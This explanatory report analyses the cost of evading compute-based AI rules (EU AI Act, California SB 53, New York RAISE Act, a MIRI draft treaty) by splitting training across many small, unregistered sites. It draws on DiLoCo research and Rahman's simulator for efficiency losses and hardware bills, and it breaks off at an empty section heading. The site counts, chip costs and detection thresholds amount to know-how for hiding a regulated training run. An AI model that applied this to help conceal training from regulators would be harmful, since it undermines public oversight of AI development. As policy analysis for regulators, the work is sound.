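# The Cost of Evading Compute-Based AI Rules by Distributed Training

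## What do compute-based rules require, and what counts as evading them?

Compute-based AI rules are laws and proposed laws that apply to an AI model according to how much computation its developer used to train it. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that require the developer of a large enough model to notify an authority, test the model or publish certain documents. A draft treaty by a group of researchers would go further by banning the largest training runs and requiring governments to register every sizeable group of AI chips.

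Developers have usually trained large models on thousands of chips in one building, and such a building is hard to hide. Since 2023, researchers have published methods for training one model at many distant sites over ordinary internet connections. A developer might use these methods to split a large run among sites too small to attract notice. How far this threatens the rules depends mostly on what it costs and how good a model the developer gets for the money.

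### Units, and why regulators chose them

Training uses arithmetic to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, as a large body of data passes through it. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and training compute is the total number of these operations a developer uses to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and the operations a chip performs per second, written FLOP/s, to the car's speed. The totals have 22 to 26 zeros, so regulators write them as powers of ten, and each step in the exponent means ten times as much computing.

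The common unit of chip capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. Nvidia introduced this processor in 2022, and it performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job together.

The draft treaty mentioned above, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives an example that connects the two units. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, if the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak speed. At the same rate, those 16 chips would take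 two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 11,700 H100s for 10^26 FLOP, or about 1,200 for 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators would rather sort models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, so they use training compute. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute in advance, that others can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford runs of that size. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though the relation is loose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy" but keep it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given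 level of capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. For such reasons, Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and would include a procedure for updating it.

The other attraction of compute-based rules is that large clusters are easy to detect and belong to few owners, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. The largest runs at the time they wrote drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. At 1,000 the picture is unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. These are rough guesses, but the trend is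 hardly in doubt, and the case for evasion by distributed training depends on it. The 11,700 H100s in the example could probably be found if they were in one place. Split into groups of 16, they would fill about 730 sites, each far smaller than anyone is confident of finding.

### Rules on models

A training threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do damage on the scale of the whole European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents,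 and protect both the model and the hardware from theft. The provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order changes to it, have it withdrawn or impose fines, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postpones many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, and enlarges the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The postponement does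 not affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the package was still under negotiation.

California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and forbids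 large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

All three laws are disclosure rules, which let a developer train a large model if it reports, tests or publishes certain things. A prohibition would forbid training above a compute threshold altogether, and none is in force anywhere, though the Commission can have an individual model withdrawn from the European market.

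What an evader gains depends on the type of rule. Under a disclosure rule, a developer could train the model openly, so secrecy spares it only some paperwork, testing and scrutiny. California requires so little of a company with small revenues that keeps its model to itself (roughly, incident reports and truthful statements) that the company has little to evade. Under a prohibition, a developer can get the model only by training it in secret.

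The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to an international body, and then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, which is closer to a licence than to disclosure. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, many of which used more than 10^24 FLOP in their original training.

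These numbers are low compared with the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they counted 50 to 100 models above the proposed ban threshold by mid-2025. They set the threshold this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

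### Rules on hardware

A registration threshold is the size above which a group of chips must be declared to an authority. The draft treaty sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory and bring it into declared facilities open to inspection, and would have to update their registers at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues support this figure partly because very few individuals own 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and because a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. Their main reason is that it makes the training threshold harder to evade: a single unregistered cluster would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, and 20 years to reach 10^25. Anyone who wanted to train a large model on unregistered hardware would have to join many clusters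 together.

The United States had a much looser rule of this type from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order introduced a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. Section 4.2(b) also told companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. This cluster rule covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could legally have avoided it by splitting the same chips between two cities.

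| Rule | Applies to | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models | 10^26 FLOP | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large companies | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
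| Draft treaty | Models | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from the lower figure; ban above the higher | Proposal |
| Draft treaty | Chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and inspection | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | Models and chips | 10^26 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre | Reporting | Revoked January 2025 |

### What spreading the chips changes

A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the same duties under California and New York law whether it uses one large cluster or 500 small sites, because both states' laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing power and don't mention where the hardware is. The EU also counts the cumulative total. Spreading the hardware across sites therefore leaves a company's duties under a rule on models unchanged and only removes evidence that they exist.

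That evidence matters because all these laws start with the developer declaring the run. If the developer doesn't, the authority has to learn of the run some other way, and the most obvious clue is a large building with a heavy power supply.

Dividing the work over time does not avoid the rules either, because the American laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. SB 53 also applies before the total reaches the threshold, since a person becomes a frontier developer on starting a run that they intend to take past it. Distributing the training across sites might even widen the law's reach. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, and on a plain reading a single site in the state would be enough.

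Drafting matters more for rules on hardware. The Executive Order covered only chips within a single data centre, but the draft treaty includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart, and separately forbids governments to break up clusters to escape registration. On paper, a distributed run on unregistered chips would violate both provisions. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026), written by a colleague of the treaty's drafters, accepts this but replies that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Each site would be small enough to go unregistered if it stood alone, and an evader whose site was discovered could deny that it was connected to the others. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster, which would make each permitted site smaller.

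Staying under a threshold is lawful. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP has not trained a frontier model under California's definition. A developer may also build on another company's model. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Better algorithms let developers do more each year without crossing a threshold, until a regulator lowers it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually recommend any changes to the state's definitions. Lawful avoidance still limits how much compute a developer can use, and an evader is by definition someone who wants more than the rules allow, or wants it without meeting the conditions.

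### Who the evader is

An evader here means a company or state that trains a regulated model in breach of the rules. Its budget is between millions and billions of dollars. A single organiser chooses the sites, pays for the chips and keeps the finished model.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, with which it is often confused. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites coordinated by one central entity, while decentralised training uses computing power contributed by a community, with no central entity in charge. Start-ups pursuing decentralisation, such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models of about 10 billion parameters over the internet, and by mid-2025 the leading companies in the field had raised about $145 million in total. A fully decentralised network would be a problem for regulators because there would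 be nobody to fine and no central point at which to shut it down. But a network that depends on volunteers has to recruit them in public, so it is poorly suited to secret training.

Distributed training is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5, and Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to spread because few sites can supply enough electricity on their own. An inspector who found two sites training one model would still need to check whether anyone had declared the training.

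The rules an organiser can break also depend on who it is. The RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, including any "group of persons acting in concert". That last phrase should cover a company that works through several front firms. A foreign government that trained a model in secret would have no obligations under the Act. Only a treaty could bind it, so evasion by states is mainly a concern for a future in which governments have signed one.

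Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads and running them in parallel at different cloud providers. Each provider runs only a modest workload and cannot tell that it is part of a larger run unless the providers share information. Kryś and colleagues think new training methods have made this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. An evader can also split a run this way by buying its own chips and placing them at many small sites.

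The word "structuring" has an older use in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money is clean. The draft treaty's ban on breaking up clusters works the same way. The laws on models do not need such a clause, because they apply to total training compute however the developer divides it. The comparison with banking is imperfect because splitting a deposit loses none of the money, whereas a training run split across twenty sites generally achieves less than the same chips would have at one.

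## How much computing is lost when training is spread across distant sites?

A developer trains a model in steps. At each step, the chips split a batch of text, and each chip uses its share to calculate how every parameter should change for the model to predict that text better. This list of changes is called the gradient. The chips then average their gradients, and each makes the same change to its copy of the model before starting the next step. This method, called data-parallel training, works well inside a data centre, where links carry 400 gigabits per second or more. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, several thousand times less.

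*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at sites with home internet connections. Sending and receiving a single gradient, at 32 bits per parameter, would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 training steps, so with one exchange per step, the run would last about 5,000 years. If each exchange were limited to ten minutes, the largest model the sites could train would have about 600 million parameters.

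Distance can waste computing in two ways. Chips may sit idle while they wait for data, or they may do work that improves the model less than the same work would in a single cluster. Distributed efficiency, written η, measures only the second loss. It is the fraction of the computing done that a single cluster would need to get the same result. At an η of 0.5, a distributed run needs twice as many operations to match a single-cluster run. Multiplying the computing done by η gives the local-equivalent compute. Low-communication training methods, which make distant sites usable at all, remove most of the idle time in exchange for a lower η.

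### Exchanging less data

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters step by step), each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, for many steps before the sites average their copies. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea to language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. Each of M replicas starts from the same shared parameters θ, takes H steps on its own data and arrives at parameters θ_m. The sites then average the distances travelled:

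Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, rather than simply moving the model to the average. Every site then starts again from the new shared parameters. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for eight workers that used the same amount of data and computing but exchanged gradients at every step, so communicating rarely did not worsen the result in this comparison. A single worker that took eight times as many steps, again with the same total computing, did better still at 14.72, but needed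 eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so the sites briefly need a fast connection and their chips sit idle until the transfer finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which lowers peak traffic but leaves the total unchanged. It also lets the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merges the fragment a few steps later. In the paper's simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, these changes, combined with rounding updates to 4 bits per number, kept chips busy 95% of the time on connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Data-parallel training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to do the same.

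Overlapping means that each site keeps working from slightly outdated parameters. In actual training runs with two replicas and up to 4 billion parameters, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that the models were about as good as with ordinary training. But the parts of the method seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a model of about 1.5 billion parameters that was trained with a five-step overlap but without the fragments, and training broke down within 500 to 900 steps.

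Sites can compress what they send in each exchange by rounding each number to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) rounded the updates of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4, and its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by only 0.09%. When they rounded to 2 bits, the loss rose by 32%, which ruined the model.

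In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used 2-bit numbers in a much larger run. Their method, SparseLoCo, splits the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The site also records what it left out and adds it to later updates. This technique, called error feedback, is probably why such rough numbers do so little damage.

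All these methods require each site to hold the entire model. If the model does not fit into a site's memory, the developer can use pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a different group of consecutive layers. The sites then have to pass on activations, the intermediate results that flow from layer to layer, and send gradients back the same way. This traffic recurs at every step, so DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations do not reduce it. It is still manageable, partly because computing grows with the square of a layer's width while activations grow only in proportion to the width, so communication takes relatively less time in large models. Activations also compress well. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis shrank them up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

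### The four penalties in η

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combined results like these in a simulator of evasion. Rahman works at MIRI, where the draft treaty originated, and takes its strictest condition as given: no site may have more than 16 H100-equivalents. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second. The simulator calculates η as a product of four factors, each equal to 1 if nothing is lost:

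η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | Cause of the loss | Size in Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Rare synchronisation | About 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Averaging over many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Compressed activations between sites that share a model | 1 if every site holds the whole model; about 0.56 with eight pipeline stages, on cautious assumptions |

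Rahman sets the first factor at η_H = 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α gets smaller as models get larger. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so an exchange every 50 steps gives an η_H of about 0.91. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 50 steps to 500 would lower η_H by only another five percentage points.

Most of the loss comes from averaging over replicas. Each replica trains on different data and moves in a different direction, and the average of several good directions may be a poor one. In Rahman's illustration, two replicas descend parallel valleys, and the average of their positions could lie on the hill between them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues measured the updates from different replicas and found them almost at right angles to one another. If M such updates all have the same length, their average is shorter by a factor of √M, which is 4 for 16 replicas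 and 25 for 625.

Rahman's largest run without pipelining uses 625 sites to train a 250-billion-parameter model, with an exchange every 19 steps, and its η is 0.152. This is the product of about 0.94 for rare synchronisation, 0.99 for compression and about 0.16 for averaging. Even without the first two losses, the evader would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster.

The factors are less separate than the formula suggests. In Rahman's results, 16 sites with gigabit connections exchange updates every 2 steps and achieve an η of 0.82. With 34 sites at 100 megabits per second, the interval is 19 steps and η is 0.37. The formula for η_H explains only about five percentage points of this difference, and doubling the number of sites should not explain the rest. The averaging penalty also seems to grow with the interval, which makes sense because replicas that work alone for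 longer drift further apart. A faster connection therefore reduces the averaging penalty as well as waiting time.

### What the experiments measured

The best evidence on averaging comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, with an exchange every 30 steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of model size and training setup, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

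With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, it was 0.7% higher at 35 million and slightly lower at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues then used their results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with two and four replicas but not eight. With two replicas, the loss was again lower than that of ordinary training, by about 0.2%. With four, it was 0.2% higher at 4 billion and 0.3% higher at 10 billion, so the gap was no longer shrinking.

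Even a 1% difference in loss represents a good deal of computing, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 0.095, and compute rises with the square of model size because a larger model is also trained on more data. By these figures, a developer with eight replicas would need about 2.2 times as much computing to close the gap at 35 million parameters, and about 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion.

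Decoupled DiLoCo, the newest version from Google, mainly addresses unreliable hardware. Its replicas do not wait for each other. A central program collects updates from the replicas that are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight replicas and found that they did as well as ordinarily trained models on tests of text and image understanding. With 16 replicas, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, mostly on images. The researchers expect larger models and more data to narrow that gap.

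*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across the United States. The groups communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The model was actually trained over long distances, but the links ran between professional data centres and had at least 20 times the bandwidth Rahman assumes for an evader.

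Covenant-72B comes closer to an evader's situation. Lidin and colleagues trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with volunteers paid through a blockchain. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An average of 16.9 sites, and at most 20, contributed to each round. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or roughly 18 H100-equivalents, which is slightly more than the draft treaty would allow without registration. The sites trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

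Lidin and colleagues state that no site downloaded faster than 500 megabits per second, which is hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and every site downloads the updates of all the others, or about 38 gigabytes in a full round. That would take ten minutes at the stated speed. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than each site. The scheme is also inherently hard to scale, because each site must download more as the number of sites grows.

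Covenant-72B, whose training was distributed, performed about as well as Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% against 65.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Rahman takes the match as support for the simulator, but the support is weak because Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data could have offset a considerable loss of efficiency. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Measuring η would require training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, which nobody has done at this size. Rahman's compression factor of 0.99 has the same weakness because it also relies on Covenant-72B.

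Earlier runs over the internet were smaller. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, had 10 billion parameters and used 6 × 10^22 FLOP across up to 14 sites, whose chips were busy 82% of the time. Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion parameters, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. According to Rahman, Covenant-72B was the largest published DiLoCo-type run as of May 2026. It used about half the compute that would trigger the draft treaty's ban, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

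This record partly reflects how little hardware such projects could gather. Covenant-72B ran on fewer than 200 chips in a typical round, and an evader with a large budget could buy many more. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind, but were still about a thousand times smaller at the end of 2025. It considers much larger runs over the internet technically feasible and doubts only that volunteer networks will find enough chips.

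These results all concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, and each site can do this alone, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. A developer loses less by spreading out when it uses a larger share of its computing for this phase, so an η calculated for pretraining probably overstates the loss for the whole project.

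### From 16 replicas to hundreds

An evader that kept every site below 16 H100-equivalents would need dozens or hundreds of sites for the training runs that current laws cover. No experiment has trained a large model across anywhere near that many sites, so every estimate of η at that scale is an extrapolation.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb, based on data from Charles and colleagues, is that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces it by the same factor, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster. Rahman's model gives a 6.6-fold loss at only 625 sites, where Epoch AI's rule would give a 3.5-fold loss. The table compares the two at the site counts in Rahman's results.

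| Sites | Replicas | Steps between exchanges | η (Rahman) | Computing needed, single cluster = 1 (Rahman) | The same by Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 19 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 101 | 101 | 19 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 625 | 625 | 19 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 2,880 | 1,440 | 3 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

In the last row, pairs of sites share each replica through pipeline parallelism and exchange updates every 3 steps. This row breaks the pattern because Rahman's model gives it a much higher η than the 625 sites above. This figure is also the least certain in the table. Rahman warns that pipelined runs are particularly sensitive to the assumed damage from compressing activations, and that with eight stages and cautious values, the useful compute of a 2,000-site run would fall by about half.

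Rahman's estimates look too pessimistic for small numbers of sites. Rahman estimates a 1.7-fold loss for seven sites training a 160-billion-parameter model. Charles and colleagues observed a loss of about 1.25-fold with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, and found that the loss shrinks as models grow. Google's experiments with eight replicas showed hardly any loss. Rahman also says that the extrapolations are typically pessimistic.

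Estimates for hundreds of sites have little experimental data behind them. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Epoch AI extrapolates its rule even further, from 8 replicas to 10,000. Both assume that the loss of computing keeps growing smoothly. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for how a model's loss depends on its size and the number of replicas. A simple power law, the kind that Epoch AI's rule implies, predicted their held-out results worst, and the best formula put the number of replicas in the exponent. The two hardly differ up to eight replicas, but at several hundred the formula with the exponent would predict a far greater loss. Charles and colleagues left the correct form as an open problem.

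One early experiment went further. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained their small model with up to 64 replicas, each taking the same number of steps, so more replicas meant more computing. Going from one replica to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.08, but going from eight to 64 lowered it only to 14.95. This appears to be a much steeper loss than either extrapolation implies. But ordinary training also gains little from larger batches, especially with a model this small, and the experiment had no ordinary run of the same size for comparison.

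New methods could also reduce the amount of computing lost. Averaging the replicas' updates shortens the combined update, so Douillard, Rush and colleagues restored its length by averaging the updates' directions and lengths separately. This made little consistent difference with eight replicas, but with 16 it raised the average score on image tests from 28.2% to 33.6%. An evader would benefit from any such advance that Google or others publish, and Rahman's replica penalty is based on earlier experiments.

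For a run on about 600 small sites, a regulator could reasonably assume that the evader needs three to seven times as much computing as a single cluster would, though both ends of that range are guesses. With fewer than ten sites, the evader probably needs well under twice as much. A low registration threshold limits the size of unregistered sites, so the evader needs more of them, which reduces η even if inspectors never find anything.

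California's threshold of 10^26 operations covers all operations used in training, with no allowance for inefficiency. Rahman's 625 sites achieve a local-equivalent compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, but at an η of 0.152 they have to perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations to do so. They would therefore exceed the threshold, while a company that trained an equally good model in one cluster could stay below it.

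## What would the hardware for an evasive training run cost?

An evader can use its distributed efficiency to work out how many chips a run needs, which largely determines the price. Rahman's simulator makes this calculation for the conditions described above, with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site and connections of 100 megabits per second. Rahman also limits the run to 740 days, for reasons explained below. For each compute target, the simulator searches for the cheapest network of sites that reaches it. The cost estimate covers chips, servers and networking equipment, but not electricity, buildings or staff.

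| Target | Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Chips | Upfront bill (Rahman) | One cluster of the same chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ban, 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 32 | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 112 | $6.3 million | $3.8 million | 1.7 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 544 | $31 million | $11 million | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,616 | $91 million | $24 million | 3.9 |
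| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 31,250 | $441 million | $67 million | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 46,080 | $2.3 billion | $66 million | 35 |
| California threshold, 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 |

The last two columns follow from Rahman's figures, assuming the single cluster also runs for 740 days and uses its chips equally well. The compute totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published them. The Llama row involves so many chips because the simulator selected an older, slower chip, which also makes that row's single cluster relatively expensive.

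The evaders considered here could afford these sums, and many ordinary companies could afford the smaller ones. The sums are also low compared with what leading developers have paid. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The evader in the table gets the same local-equivalent compute for $91 million, despite its poor efficiency, because it has newer chips and two years to use them.

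### The bill for 10^25 FLOP, step by step

Rahman's network for 10^25 FLOP has 34 sites with 16 chips each. At $28,000 per chip, the 544 chips cost $15.2 million. They also need servers to sit in, with ordinary processors, memory and links between neighbouring chips, and the servers need a network. Rahman accounts for these with two multipliers from Cottier and colleagues:

544 × $28,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 = $30.7 million

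Cottier and colleagues obtained the 1.64 multiplier by comparing the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server with the price of eight separate chips. They had both prices for three older generations, and the ratio ranged from 1.54 to 1.69. The 1.23 multiplier comes from a reference design for large H100 clusters, in which equipment for linking servers makes up about 19% of the total cost, so the total is the cost of everything else divided by 0.81. Together, the two multipliers double the price of the chips.

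One chip has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 544 chips running at full speed for 740 days could perform 6.9 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, even in the best data centres, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. Rahman's totals imply a utilisation of about 40% of peak. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which builds on the same simulator, also uses 40%. At that rate the chips would perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which an η of 0.37 reduces to a local-equivalent compute of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

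A single cluster has an η of 1, so it would need only about 200 of these chips, costing about $11 million. This is why Rahman says that distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. The more exact ratio is 1/0.37, or 2.7.

The assumptions about chip speed affect the evader's cost but barely change its ratio to a compliant developer's cost, because both would use the same chips. At 50% utilisation, which the treaty's drafters assumed in their examples, 10^25 FLOP would cost the evader about $25 million. At 30%, it would cost $41 million. If the evader had to use 16-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform at half the speed, the cost would double to about $61 million. The last two figures are slightly too low, because using more chips also means more sites and a lower η.

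### Why the ratio does not stay at three

The threefold ratio holds only near 10^25 FLOP. It rises from 6.6 at the compute of Llama 3.1-405B to 35 at that of GPT-5.

This sudden rise appears to come from idle chips rather than from η, which is higher for 10^26 FLOP (0.39) than for Llama (0.15). In the two largest runs, pairs of sites share each copy of the model, and the totals imply that the chips achieve less than 3% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in the smaller runs. They are idle for more than nine-tenths of the time in which they could be computing, presumably because they are waiting for data over a slow connection. An evader with a bill of $3.8 billion would spend most of it on idle chips.

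That means the $3.8 billion figure could easily be wrong. Rahman warns of substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 10^26 FLOP, and this one appears too high. In the simulator's smaller runs, η falls fairly steadily as the number of sites grows. If it kept falling at the same rate and the chips were kept busy, 10^26 FLOP would cost somewhat less than $2 billion. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that the simulator may have missed a cheaper option. Parshall found a fault in how the simulator searches for configurations and corrected it before using the simulator.

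The laws also count wasted operations, so crossing a threshold costs less than these figures suggest. On Rahman's assumptions, a network could pass 10^25 operations with about $12 million of hardware, and California's threshold of 10^26 with about $110 million. The model would be worse than one trained with the same number of operations in a single cluster, so an evader has little reason to aim for the threshold itself. Rahman's figure of $3.8 billion for evading California's law is much higher because, on the most optimistic reading, it is the price of a model as good as 10^26 operations could produce without waste.

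### Faster connections and larger sites

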